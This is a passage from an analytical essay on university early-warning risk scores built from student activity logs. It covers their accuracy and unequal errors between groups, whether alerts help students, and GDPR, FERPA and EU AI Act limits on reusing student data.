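| Missed a week after a death in the family | No login, missing work, low average | 75 | Yes | Yes |
| Commutes two hours and works offline, with an average of 78 percent | No login, low attendance | 50 | No | Yes |
| Logs in every day but has stopped doing the work | Missing work, low average | 50 | No | Yes |
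| Attends and submits everything, with an average of 55 percent | Low average | 25 | No | No |

When the threshold falls from 60 to 40, the system flags two more students. One has stopped working and may need help. The other is the commuter, who downloads her readings on Sunday, studies them on the train and misses some early classes because of the timetable. She is doing well, but both students have 50 points, so the adviser can't tell them apart on the list.

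With four equal indicators, the score can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, so it is less precise than it looks. Raising the threshold from 60 to 70 would change nothing, while lowering it from 51 to 50 would also flag every student with two indicators. Of the 16 possible combinations of indicators, a threshold of 60 flags five and a threshold of 40 flags eleven. A score of 50 also does not mean a 50 percent chance of failing, because nobody has compared the score with what happened to earlier students.

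A risk score can count one event several times. Suppose the bereaved student had 85 percent on each of her first three assignments and missed the next two. If the gradebook counts missing work as zero, her average falls to 51 percent. She then gets 25 points for not logging in, 25 for the missing work and 25 for the low average. Her score of 75 suggests three separate problems, although all the points come from a single week away from the university. The flag may still help her, since she could probably use an extension.

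The system's most worrying omission may be the student with an average of 55 percent, who does everything the university asks and still does not understand the material. The system never flags him because three of its four indicators measure whether students turn up and hand in work. He would need help with the subject more than encouragement to take part.

Different weights would change which students are flagged. If a missing login were worth 10 points, low attendance 20, missing work 30 and a low average 40, the commuter would have 30 points and would not be flagged at either threshold. The student with the 55 percent average would have 40 and would be flagged at the lower one. The scores would change because the university had changed its view of what indicates trouble, even though neither student had done anything differently.

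According to Varadaraju and Vijayakumar, the education researchers Sharon Slade and Paul Prinsloo have argued that learning analytics depends on assumptions about what counts as normal or risky behaviour. For example, a week without a login is a warning only if a normal student logs in every week. A student who lives on campus and has reliable internet probably does, but one who shares a laptop with two sisters is less likely to. The assumption can count against her even if nobody meant harm or knew they were making it. The people who wrote the rule may just have pictured a student like the ones they knew.

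Every entry about the commuter is correct, so a right to correct inaccurate records would not help her. She would have to dispute the meaning someone had given those entries.

### When the adviser writes

The last change in meaning happens when the adviser acts on the flag. If she can see which indicators produced the score, she can mention the missed classes and ask the commuter whether the timetable is a problem. If she can see only "at risk", she may send a general message about the importance of engaging with the course. The commuter has spent ten hours that week reading on trains and could fairly take this as an insult.

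The message can also create new records. If the commuter does not reply because she thinks it is a mistake, the adviser's system may list her as "contacted, no response". A colleague who opens her file next term will then see a student who did not log in, did not attend and ignored an offer of help. The first two facts came from the log and the attendance list, but the third exists only because of the alert.

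Even a successful alert can distort later predictions. If the student who had stopped working gets help and passes, next year's training data will include someone who missed two assignments, had a low average and passed. A model trained on enough cases like this could learn that such students do not need help. To avoid that, the university would have to record who received help and account for it, which means keeping even more data about students.

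### Can a new meaning breach privacy?

These changes can happen without anyone outside the university seeing the records. If privacy only means keeping information from the wrong people, a lecturer who could already read the log does not invade anyone's privacy by using a score calculated from it.

In 2004, the philosopher of technology Helen Nissenbaum argued that privacy depends on whether information flows according to the norms of the setting in which people originally shared it, which she called contextual integrity. For example, patients tell their doctors things they would not tell an employer. A doctor who passes this information to an employer breaks the norms of medicine, even though the patient had already shared it with the doctor.

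The theory uses five features to describe a flow of information. The table compares a page view with a risk score when the same lecturer sees both.

| Feature of the flow | Page view | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it is about | The student | The student |
| Who sends it | The student, through the LMS | A model, perhaps from an outside company |
| Who receives it | The lecturer | The lecturer |
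| What kind of information it is | She opened the reading on Tuesday | She will probably fail |
| On what terms | To run the course | To decide who needs attention |

A change in any of the five parameters can break the norms, even if the recipient stays the same. Here the sender, the kind of information and the terms have all changed, which is a reason to look more closely but does not settle whether the new flow is acceptable. Nissenbaum also asks whether the flow serves the purposes of the setting and how it affects the people in it, since otherwise her theory would forbid every improvement.

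The purpose of a course is to help students learn. If the lecturer uses the score to offer a student help with the next assignment, the new flow of information probably serves that purpose, and few students would object. If the same lecturer uses the same score to decide whom to recommend for a scholarship, the student loses an opportunity because of something she has not done and may never do. This second use seems to be a breach.

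The kind of information can matter even when the lecturer means well. Students expect lecturers to know whether they have handed in their work, but they usually expect to decide for themselves whether to tell a lecturer that they are depressed. If software turns a pattern of late-night logins into a warning about a student's mood, the lecturer receives a claim about the student's health that the student did not choose to make. On Nissenbaum's account, this can breach the student's privacy even though no new person has seen her data, and it may do so even if the guess is wrong.

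One objection is that an inference is not a flow of information, since a lecturer who looks at the log and concludes that a student is behind has received nothing new. If her reasoning counted as a breach of privacy, teaching would be impossible. This objection is fair for conclusions the lecturer reaches herself, but it is weaker for a dashboard, which gives her a conclusion she did not reach and perhaps could not have reached. The hardest case is a lecturer who builds a small model in her own spreadsheet, which the theory does not clearly resolve.

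The theory also depends on identifiable norms, and those for learning analytics are still unsettled. The London students whom Freccero and colleagues interviewed knew little about learning analytics, so they had hardly accepted it, but they did not simply reject it once they understood it. Expectations may also change. If every university shows lecturers a risk score, students will come to expect it, and the practice would then pass a test based on expectations alone because it was common. The theory's question about the purposes of education is therefore more useful to a university deciding what to do.

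### What teachers have always done

Many lecturers would find this discussion strange, because teachers have always drawn conclusions from how students behave. They notice who sits at the back, who has stopped asking questions and whose essays have become careless. A good teacher asks a student privately whether everything is all right, and students are often grateful for it later. On this view, an early alert does the same in a first-year course of 600, where no lecturer can know everyone. It may also be fairer, because it applies one rule to every student, whereas a lecturer is more likely to notice the students she likes.

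Varadaraju and Vijayakumar point out that student data "are never self-explanatory", so a university that wants to use them has to interpret them. This is a strong argument against anyone who objects to interpretation itself. The commuter might also have fared no better with a lecturer who assumed that students who miss early classes are lazy.

Scale matters, however, because an automated system can repeat one mistake across many students. A lecturer with 30 students forms an impression of each from many small things, most of which nobody writes down. A system that checks the same four indicators every week for 5,000 first-year students makes 240,000 checks in 12 weeks. Lecturers also make mistakes, but they make different ones, so a student whom one lecturer thinks lazy may have another who knows that she works offline on the train. If the university applies one rule in every course, the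 rule misjudges every commuter who works offline, and does so in all of their courses.

Students can also see when a teacher is watching them, know roughly what the teacher can observe, and can explain themselves after class. But few know which of their clicks count towards a risk score, so they have no occasion to explain, for example, that they clicked less because they had printed the reading.

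Permanence matters at least as much. A lecturer who thought in October that a student was struggling will usually have changed her mind by June if the student did well, and in a few years she will have forgotten her earlier judgement. A database keeps a risk score from October unless someone deletes it, and the details that would explain the score may no longer be there. Teachers' judgements can also last in references and written reports, but teachers write those deliberately and for a particular reader, whereas an automatic score is recorded without anyone deciding to write it. A student who had one bad autumn in her first year could still have "at risk" in her file when she applies for a master's degree at the same university three years later.

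## How much behavioural data improve predictions, and whom the predictions misjudge

A university needs a good reason to keep activity logs, because they can expose or misrepresent students. It has to keep grades and enrolment records anyway, so the benefit of adding the logs is only how much they improve on predictions made from those records, and only if that improvement leads to better help for students.

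### What the LMS adds to ordinary records

In *Is Big Data Better?*, Bird, Castleman and colleagues measured how much behavioural data improve predictions at Virginia's 23 community colleges, which admit almost anyone and use the learning platform Canvas. They had data on 226,784 students in 2,646 courses from summer 2019 to spring 2021, excluding spring 2020, when the pandemic disrupted grading. They predicted whether a student would finish a course with an A, B or C rather than a D, an F or a withdrawal.

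The researchers trained random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the earlier terms and tested them on spring 2021. One version used only administrative records, such as previous grades, credits earned and the average grade in the course. Another used only LMS features, such as clicks, time online and the share of assignments handed in on time. A third used both. They included LMS activity from only the first quarter of the course they were predicting, so that staff would still have time to act.

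They compared the models by AUC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen successful student as more likely to succeed than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

| Data used | Returning students | New students |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative records only | 0.855 | 0.728 |
| LMS only | 0.778 | 0.775 |
| Both | 0.872 | 0.825 |

Adding LMS data would put about 17 more of every 1,000 such pairs of returning students in the right order, and about 97 more of every 1,000 pairs of new students.

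The gain was larger for new students because the colleges knew little else about them. A returning student who failed two courses last year looks at risk before the course begins. For a new student, the colleges had no earlier college grades, only details such as how many credits the student was taking and how past students had done in the course. Predicting success for every new student would have been right 70.9 percent of the time. The model based on administrative records was right only 72.7 percent of the time, and adding LMS data raised this to 79.0 percent.

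Bird and colleagues suggest that school transcripts could also substantially improve predictions for new students. They expect LMS data to add less at selective universities, which often already have school grades and entrance exam scores.

The gain may also be smaller in ordinary teaching. Because of the pandemic, about 94 percent of the records in the test term came from online courses, where students do more in the LMS. Among the few new students taught in person, the AUC of the LMS-only model fell to 0.647. In models built for single courses, LMS data alone gave an AUC of 0.81 in English composition but only 0.70 in pre-calculus, where students clicked less and posted much less. However, the researchers left out assignment grades from Canvas because teachers recorded them inconsistently, so a university with reliable gradebooks might gain more.

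### How few features are enough, and how early

Most of the accuracy came from a small part of the data. For new students, 12 measures of activity in the first quarter of the course gave an AUC of 0.754, compared with 0.775 when the researchers added activity in the students' other courses. For returning students, 41 general features, mostly about past academic performance, gave 0.843, compared with 0.872 for all 329 features. The raw LMS data took up one to two terabytes per term. A college that needed the data only for prediction could compute the 12 measures and then delete the page views used to calculate them.

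Grades from the current course may do even better. Osborne and Lang, in *Predictive Identification of At-Risk Students*, used only gradebook data from the end of week 5 of the spring 2022 semester. Their model predicted with 88 percent accuracy whether a student would pass, and the current grade was one of four significant predictors. That accuracy is hard to judge without knowing what share of the students passed. But staff and students already understand that a low mark after five weeks is a warning, and nobody needs to infer anything from the student's habits to see it.

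*Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) similarly suggests that an easily obtained subset of the available data could serve as an imperfect first check for who will leave college. Staff would then look more carefully at the students it flags.

Waiting for more data does not always improve predictions much. In the German computer science courses that Schwerter and colleagues studied, the AUC of the simplest model rose from 0.73 to 0.81 over the first four weeks and then stayed between 0.75 and 0.80. These figures are probably too favourable, because the researchers tested the model on the same course they had trained it on. A random forest tested this way reached an AUC of 1.00 but did no better than the simple model in other courses, which suggests that it had largely overfitted to the students in its training data. When the researchers applied the models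 to the other university in the study, the predictions were generally close to random.

Collecting more data can still be reasonable, because even a small improvement can affect many students in a large system. By the Virginia figures, adding LMS data would produce about eight more correct flags per 1,000 course enrolments by returning students, or roughly 2,000 more in a single term across the state. But finding those cases requires processing every student's activity, and a longer log makes students easier to identify and reveals more about their lives. Where the gain is this small, a university should start with grades and add activity data only if a test on its own students shows a worthwhile improvement. The case for LMS data is much stronger in first-year online courses with high failure rates.

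### What an adviser's list would contain

An adviser cannot tell from a model's AUC how many of the students the model flags need help. Suppose 150 of 1,000 students will fail a course, and the model flags 70 percent of them but also 20 percent of those who will pass. It then flags 275 students, of whom 105 will fail.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Will fail (150) | 105 | 45 |
| Will pass (850) | 170 | 680 |

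The adviser receives 275 names, of which 105, or 38 percent, belong to students who would have failed. False alarms outnumber correct alarms, even though the model flags most of the students who would fail, because far more students pass than fail. If she meets each student on the list for half an hour, she will spend about 138 hours, 85 of them with students who would have passed.

The share of flagged students who would fail is called precision:

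precision = (c × b) / (c × b + w × (1 − b)),

where b is the share of all students who will fail, c is the share of those students that the model catches, and w is the share of passing students that it wrongly flags. With the same c and w, precision would be 60 percent in a course where 30 percent fail, but only 16 percent where 5 percent fail. A university that buys a model on the strength of its results in a difficult course could therefore be disappointed in an easier one.

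The Virginia results allow the same calculation with real data. This table gives approximate numbers per 1,000 course enrolments.

| | Returning, administrative records | Returning, with LMS data | New, administrative records | New, with LMS data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 130 | 138 | 147 | 178 |
| Wrongly flagged | 86 | 78 | 129 | 98 |
| Missed | 92 | 84 | 144 | 113 |

For new students, LMS data raised precision from 53 to 64 percent. Of every 1,000 new students, 291 did not succeed, and the full model missed 113 of them. A college without a model still has to decide whom to help, so the models should also be compared with simpler methods. The full models caught 23 to 37 percent more of the unsuccessful students than a simple rule based on either past grades or total clicks.

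The full model was weakest near the pass mark. Among returning students, it flagged 78 percent of those who withdrew and 62 percent of those who got an F, but only 37 percent of those who got a D. Some of the students it missed may have been among the easiest to help, because they needed only a slightly better grade.

How much error is acceptable depends on how a college responds to the predictions. Bird and colleagues point out that a college may tolerate many false alarms if it only sends a message, which takes little effort, but needs better accuracy if each flag uses up scarce advising time.

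### Unequal errors between groups

The students whom a model misjudges are not a random selection. Gándara, Anahideh and colleagues (2024), in *Inside the Black Box*, used a nationally representative US dataset of 15,244 people who were in tenth grade in 2002. For those who went to a four-year college, they predicted who would earn a bachelor's degree within eight years of finishing school. The 27 features included grades, family background and the type of school, but nothing from an LMS. These were the errors of their random forest:

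| Group | Graduates whom the model expected to fail | Non-graduates whom the model expected to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 6% | 73% |
| White | 12% | 65% |
| Black | 19% | 33% |
| Hispanic | 21% | 28% |

The harm depends on how a university uses the predictions. In *Using AI to predict student success in higher education*, Gándara and Anahideh (2025) explain that in admissions, such errors could exclude Black and Hispanic applicants who would have graduated. If the university used the predictions to decide whom to support, it would help some Black and Hispanic students who do not need it and miss White and Asian students who do.

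*Are Algorithms Biased in Education?* (Bird, Castleman and Song, 2023) appears to reach the opposite conclusion for Virginia's community colleges, finding that its models overestimated Black students' chances of succeeding in a course. Among students in the lowest 30 percent of predicted course success, 53.8 percent of White students succeeded, compared with 47.2 percent of Black students. If the colleges offered help to the lowest 10 percent, removing this bias would increase the number of Black students offered help by 23.3 percent and reduce the number of White students by 14 percent.

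The two studies differ mostly in what they measured. Gándara and her co-authors counted how many of the students who graduated the model had predicted would fail, while the Virginia researchers counted how many students succeeded among those the model rated as similar. When the Virginia researchers applied Gándara's kind of measure to their own data, they too found that the model seemed to underestimate Black students.

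For example, suppose a model gives every student a risk of either 20 or 60 percent, these risks are exactly right in both groups, and the university flags those at 60 percent.

| | Group A (100 students) | Group B (100 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Students at 20 percent risk | 80 | 50 |
| Students at 60 percent risk | 20 | 50 |
| Students who pass | 72 | 60 |
| Passing students whom the model flags | 8 (11 percent) | 20 (33 percent) |
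| Students who fail | 28 | 40 |
| Failing students whom the model misses | 16 (57 percent) | 10 (25 percent) |

The score means the same thing in both groups, but a passing student in Group B is three times as likely to be wrongly flagged, because more students in Group B are at high risk. Researchers have proved that when groups succeed at different rates, an imperfect model cannot have both accurate scores and equal error rates in every group. A university therefore must choose which kind of fairness it needs. For allocating the last few places with a tutor, the Virginia measure is more relevant, because it shows whether a lower-risk student gets a place ahead of a higher-risk one.

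### What correction methods achieved

Gándara and her co-authors tested four ways to reduce the gaps. Two changed the data before training, for example by giving more weight to successful students from disadvantaged groups, and made little difference. The other two built a fairness requirement into the training and worked better, but none of the four removed the gaps. In the best case, the share of Hispanic graduates who the model predicted would fail fell from 21 percent to about 2 percent. A model can lower this share partly by predicting success more often, in which case it may miss more Hispanic students who need help.

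Universities that buy a prediction system usually cannot retrain it and have to adjust its results afterwards. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six such adjustments on 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario. They built their own model to stand in for a supplier's, using only data available when students enrolled. Among students who did not complete their programmes on time, the model, before any adjustment, missed 56 percent of international students and 44 percent of domestic students. It missed 67 percent of those over 35 and 43 percent of those under 25.

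The adjustments mostly moved errors from one group to another. Two of them treated the smallest group as disadvantaged, but in this college that group was international students, whom the model already favoured. One of these two adjustments raised the share of struggling international students the model missed from 56 to 77 percent. Another method made the groups' predicted success rates almost equal, but only by flagging about half of all students, when advisers could handle perhaps 8 to 25 percent. McConvey and colleagues call adjustments "fairness theatre" when they make the figures on a dashboard look fair while the errors that affect students remain or get worse. The researchers could not test a real supplier's model, so the exact numbers may not apply to one.

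Activity logs might reduce some of these gaps. Gándara and her co-authors cite a 2020 study which found that every data source except clicks produced too many predictions of failure for at least one minority group. The Virginia models in the bias study did not use LMS data, and their bias was more than twice as large for first-time students as for returning ones, probably because the colleges had less data on new students. LMS data improve accuracy most for first-time students, so they might make predictions fairer for them too. That isn't certain, though, because click counts may also mislead more often for students who share a computer or work offline.

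### Checking for bias requires sensitive data

A university can only find out whether a model misjudges disabled students if it knows which students are disabled. Ethnicity and disability are among the facts students have most reason to keep private, but the university has to hold this special category data to check whether its use of less sensitive data is fair.

Leaving ethnicity out of a model does not remove bias. The Virginia models did not use race but were still biased because other features differed between Black and White students. Black students' average grades, for example, were 15 to 20 percent lower. Adding race to the model that predicted course results reduced the bias without making the model noticeably less accurate. Making more use of race in a second model, which predicted whether students would complete a degree, increased the bias. The same researchers built both models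 from the same colleges' records, so a university can't know in advance whether using ethnicity will reduce bias.

Incomplete data can make it impossible to check for bias. The Ontario college had first-generation status for only 47 percent of its students, so McConvey and colleagues could not test for bias against those who were the first in their family to attend college. The college had also combined non-binary students, those who preferred not to state their gender and those with missing data into one category of 154 people. Only 42 of these students were in the test data, and the reported rates imply that about 18 of the 42 had succeeded. With so few students, one more or one fewer error among those who succeeded would change their error rate by more than five percentage points.

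The check can be done without showing anyone's ethnicity to advisers or the model. A few analysts could test the model once a year on past students, using group data kept in a separate file, and report only error rates. Some exposure would remain, because someone still has to collect the data and keep them secure. The check also depends on students being willing to disclose their ethnicity. If those who most fear discrimination decline, the error rates will be least reliable for the students the check is meant to protect.

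### Whether alerts help students

An accurate and fair prediction helps a student only if it leads to action. None of these accuracy studies tested whether alerts improved students' results, and McConvey and colleagues say there is limited evidence that interventions based on early-warning predictions reduce dropout. Kelli Bird, lead author on the Virginia studies, has written of a disconnect between predicting how students will do and supporting them, according to a summary by the Canadian news service Academica.

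Universities often cannot tell from their own records whether an alert worked. *An Auditable Policy-Simulation Framework for Student Dropout in Intervention-Free Data* (2026) notes that many of them offer support ad hoc and do not document it well enough to evaluate it systematically. Even good records can mislead, because students who answer an adviser's email are probably more motivated than those who ignore it and would have done better anyway. Some flagged students have just had a bad week and would recover without help. A university that compares their marks before and after the alert would credit the alert for their recovery.

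A randomised trial avoids these problems by assigning help at random. If advisers do not have time for every flagged student, a lottery is also a fair way to choose. But comparing flagged students who did and did not get an adviser would measure only the effect of the adviser. To measure the effect of the prediction, the university would need a third group in which advisers gave the same amount of help to students chosen without the risk score, perhaps at random or by their latest mark.

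In the invented course of 1,000 students, suppose advisers can meet 275 students, and a meeting prevents failure for one in ten of those who would otherwise fail. If the advisers choose students at random, they will meet about 41 who would otherwise fail and prevent about 4 failures. If they use the model's list, they will meet 105 and prevent about 10 or 11, so the prediction helps them prevent about 6 more. If the meetings do not work, even an accurate prediction will not reduce failures.

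Effects of this size are hard to detect. Preventing 10 failures in 1,000 students would lower the failure rate from 15 to 14 percent. A trial would need roughly 19,000 students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that with the usual statistical test. If it included only flagged students, about 2,500 in each group would be enough, because failure is more common among them and the effect is not averaged over unflagged students. A trial with a few hundred students that found no effect could rule out a large benefit but not a modest one.

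Trials also need to look for harm. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) warns that a risk label can change how staff treat a student and reduce the support they offer, which could bring about the predicted failure. It recommends measuring whether being flagged helps or harms students, and showing staff ways to support a student instead of labels that describe the student as deficient. An alert may also suggest to a student who was doing well that the university does not think she belongs there.

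The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of the activity log's value. If every flagged student receives help and it prevents one failure in ten, the improvement from LMS data in Virginia would prevent about three more failures per 1,000 course enrolments by new students, and fewer than one per 1,000 by returning students. More effective help would raise both figures in proportion, so a college might help returning students more by hiring another tutor than by analysing their LMS activity.

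## Legal limits on using student records for a new purpose

A university may not be free to use activity data in its predictions, even if the data would clearly improve them. It usually collected the data to run courses, so predicting who will fail is a secondary use, meaning a use for something other than the original purpose.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the purposes for which student records may be used, while the US Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974 (FERPA) mainly controls who may see them. The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed parts of it.

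### May the university reuse the record?

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, an organisation must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and it may not use them later in ways incompatible with those purposes. A university that told students from the start that it would use their logins to predict failure has no new purpose to justify, but its description of the purpose must be precise. In 2013 the EU's data protection authorities advised that a purpose such as "improving users' experience" is usually too vague.

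If neither consent nor a specific law covers the new purpose, the university has to weigh five factors. The table applies them to two hypothetical uses of the same risk score.

| Factor | Offering help to students who may fail | Ranking students for a scholarship |
|---|---|---|
| Link between the old and new purposes | Close, since both concern learning on the course | Weak |
| Context in which the university collected the data | Students expect staff to notice missing work | Students do not expect their reading habits to affect their funding |
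| Nature of the data | Logins and submissions; private messages would weigh against reuse | The same |
| Possible consequences | An unnecessary email | The loss of several thousand euros |
| Safeguards | Few staff see the scores, and the university deletes them after the course | The committee needs names and scores |

The offer of help would probably pass, and the ranking would probably fail. But the GDPR does not assign weights to the factors, so two careful universities could reach different conclusions in a closer case. A university that goes ahead must tell students about the new purpose before using their records for it.

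Under the GDPR, reusing student records for research or statistics is presumed compatible with the original purpose if the university applies suitable safeguards. A researcher may therefore be able to study which patterns in old logs came before failure, but the presumption does not cover an adviser who uses those patterns to identify current students who may fail.

Every use also needs a legal basis, such as consent or a public task. Cormack's *A Data Protection Framework for Learning Analytics* proposed one basis for finding patterns in student data and another for applying them to individual students. A university would look for patterns on the basis of its legitimate interest in improving its teaching, provided that students' own interests did not outweigh this. It would then ask for a student's consent before applying a pattern to that student. The data protection authorities had similarly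 advised in 2013 that predicting the behaviour of individuals would normally require opt-in consent.

Cormack wrote before the GDPR replaced the earlier EU directive. Under the GDPR, public authorities cannot rely on legitimate interests for their official tasks, so a public university would more likely rely on its public task of providing education. It is still useful to distinguish training a model on last year's students from scoring current ones, because only scoring can change how staff treat the students involved.

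These rules still apply to a pseudonymised log if the university can link the codes to students. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws* explains that, under the proposal, data would count as personal only for an organisation that could itself identify someone from them. That could have made it easier for a university to give a coded log to a company.

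The EU's member states rejected this change. In October 2026 they agreed in the Council of the EU to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose political groups were far apart that month, according to Ströbele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*. The package was still a proposal on 17 November, when Turki (2026) wrote about it in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, so the existing GDPR rules still apply.

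The UK changed its version of the compatibility test in February 2026, when the main data protection provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force. The new test is similar, but the Act adds a list of purposes that automatically count as compatible, such as responding to an emergency or safeguarding a vulnerable person. The list does not include routinely predicting which students will fail, but it does allow a university that finds a threat of suicide in a message to act on it without weighing the test's factors.

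FERPA has no test of whether a new use of student records is compatible with the purpose they were collected for. It covers education records, which relate directly to a student and are kept by a university or someone acting for it. A university generally needs a student's written consent to disclose identifiable information from these records. The most important of the many exceptions lets it share records with "school officials" who have a "legitimate educational interest". The university defines both terms in a notice it must publish every year.

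An adviser who looks at risk scores will usually meet the definition of a school official under FERPA. A software company can also meet it if the company does work that the university would otherwise give its own staff and the university directly controls how the company uses the records. Another exception to FERPA's consent requirement covers studies carried out for universities to develop predictive tests or improve teaching. FERPA therefore limits who may see a log far more than what the university may do with it.

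Borgman places learning management systems among the data sources that universities only partly govern, between deliberate collections such as research data and incidental ones such as security footage. Some data also fall outside FERPA. According to 2014 guidance from the US Department of Education, FERPA does not protect metadata, such as the time a student spent on an activity, once a company has removed everything that could identify the student. It is doubtful that a log with precise timestamps could meet that standard, because a few known times can be enough to identify a student.

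Students also have little power to enforce FERPA. In 2002 the US Supreme Court ruled that they cannot sue a university for breaking FERPA's disclosure rules. They can complain to the Department of Education, which can withdraw a university's federal funding but has apparently never done so. Under the GDPR, students can complain to a regulator and claim compensation in court.

### Are inferred traits special category data?

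The GDPR forbids organisations to use special category data, which includes data about health and religion, unless one of a short list of exceptions applies, such as explicit consent. Activity logs rarely state such details about a student, so whether the ban covers the logs depends largely on whether it extends to traits that can be inferred from them.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in 2022 that data from which a sensitive trait can be deduced are special category data under the GDPR. The case concerned a Lithuanian law that required people in certain publicly funded posts to declare their private interests, including the name of a spouse or partner. An ethics commission published much of this information online. Readers can often deduce sexual orientation from the names of a couple. The Court reasoned that the GDPR covers data "revealing" such traits, and that a narrow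 reading would undermine the stronger protection that legislators had intended.

The Court went further in two later judgments. In a 2023 case about Meta, which tracked people's visits to other companies' websites, the Court held that it does not matter whether the information revealed is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it. In 2024 it ruled that orders from an online pharmacy are health data even if the medicine needs no prescription and the customer may be buying it for someone else.

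By this reasoning, a flag for possible depression is almost certainly health data. The stricter rules would also protect students who are wrongly flagged, because an incorrect flag is still information about their health.

The raw log is harder to classify. If any conceivable inference were enough, almost every record of human behaviour would be special category data. The Court's cases involved short deductions that an ordinary reader could make, such as inferring an illness from a medicine. Inferring a health condition from extra time on every quiz comes close to that, but inferring one from a login at 2:00 does not. Under the UK regulator's guidance, classification depends on how certain the inference is and whether the organisation is drawing it deliberately. This seems workable for universities, since a log kept to fix faults would not be special category data, but it could become so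 when an analyst starts looking for signs of illness.

A leaked draft of the Commission's Digital Omnibus would have limited special category data to data that directly reveal a trait, which would have excluded most inferences from logs. Brandstätter (2025) reported in *Simplifying of EU privacy rules leaves sensitive data definition untouched* that the Commission removed this change before publishing the package.

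The UK's 2025 Act also kept the existing categories and lets ministers add new ones. However, UK courts do not have to follow EU court judgments made since the end of 2020. They may take the Lithuanian case into account, but a UK university cannot be sure they would apply it.

FERPA has no stricter tier for sensitive records. Jones notes in *Learning analytics and higher education* that a university's student information system may come to hold disciplinary reports and health information alongside grades. The school official exception applies to all of these, so their protection depends on how carefully the university decides who needs to see each kind of record.

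Discrimination law gives students some further protection. The Americans with Disabilities Act protects people whom an institution treats worse because it regards them as having an impairment, even if they have none. A student who lost a place on a programme because software had wrongly suggested that they had a serious mental illness might have a claim. The Act would not help a student who objected only to the university making the guess.

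### May a score decide?

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. An email offering help is unlikely to qualify, but a refusal of admission would. The right does not apply if the decision is based on the person's explicit consent, is necessary for a contract, or is authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. An organisation relying on consent or a contract must still let the person obtain human review, state their view and contest the decision.

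After the EU court's 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, it is doubtful that a university can comply with the rules on automated decisions just by having a member of staff sign each one. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the person would have had no effective protection, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender could not have explained the score.

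Suppose a model ranks 200 scholarship applicants, and a committee rejects 98 of the 100 with the worst scores. The committee draws heavily on the model, despite the two exceptions. However, the Court did not set a percentage that counts as drawing heavily, and the scores might agree with the committee's own judgement. The university would have a much better defence if committee members had read each application and could give reasons that did not mention the score.

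People subject to such decisions can also ask for an explanation. In February 2025 the Court considered an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check. It ruled that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used their data. Providing a mathematical formula would not be enough, but showing how different data would have changed the result could help.

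Such an explanation is easy to give for a simple rule. The university could tell the student who missed a week after a death in the family that without the 25 points for missing assignments, her score would have been 50, below the threshold of 60. This would be harder to do for a score produced by hundreds of decision trees.

The right to correct data is less useful against a prediction. A predicted 64 percent risk of failing was not necessarily wrong just because the student passed. In 2017 the Court held that an examiner's comments on a trainee accountant's script were the trainee's personal data, so candidates can ask to see such comments. It also said that candidates cannot use the right of correction to change wrong answers, because the answers accurately show what they knew at the time. The right would not help the commuter who studied offline either. But if her university relies on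 its public task as the legal basis for using her data, she can object, and the university must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

FERPA gives US students a right to see their records and to challenge any that are inaccurate or misleading. Challenging a record as misleading might suit the commuter better than the GDPR's right of correction, although students cannot use such a challenge to dispute a judgement such as a grade. A university has up to 45 days to respond to a request to see records, which would have been far too slow for the medical students whom Dartmouth accused of cheating. FERPA also exempts notes that a teacher makes as a memory aid and does not share, which could include a private spreadsheet of predictions.

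FERPA does not restrict automated decisions. UK law still does, but the 2025 Act relaxed its restrictions. Organisations may now automate significant decisions on most legal bases, provided they tell the people affected and offer human review and a way to contest the result. The old restrictions remain only for decisions that use special category data. A UK university could therefore more easily automate a decision based on grades than one based on inferred depression.

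The Commission also proposed to loosen Article 22 for decisions connected with contracts. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, found that the first compromise text discussed in the Council appeared to remove changes to the article's structure. Until the Council and Parliament agree on a change, the existing article and the SCHUFA judgment remain the law in the EU.

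### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems as products, whether or not anyone reuses data. It imposes the heaviest duties on high-risk systems. In education, these are systems intended to:

- decide on admission or assign people to institutions
- evaluate learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assess what level of education a person should receive or can access
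- detect prohibited behaviour during tests

A model that helps choose applicants is clearly on this list, but early alerts are harder to classify. A model that estimates a student's grade and recommends extra exercises arguably evaluates learning outcomes to steer learning. One that only predicts whether a student will leave the university fits less well. The Act exempts some listed systems that pose little risk, for example because they perform a narrow preparatory task, but never those that profile individuals. A risk score is a form of profiling, so the supplier of a listed product that generates one could not use this exemption.

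A rule written entirely by staff may fall outside the EU AI Act. The Act's definition of AI requires some capacity to infer how to produce an output, and its introduction excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people. A university could therefore face strict duties under the Act for a trained model but none for a staff-written rule that uses four indicators and a threshold, even if both flagged the same students. The GDPR would still apply to both.

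Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Universities that use such a system must assign competent staff to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and tell students when it helps make decisions about them. Public universities must also assess its effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Students can ask for an explanation of the system's role in significant decisions.

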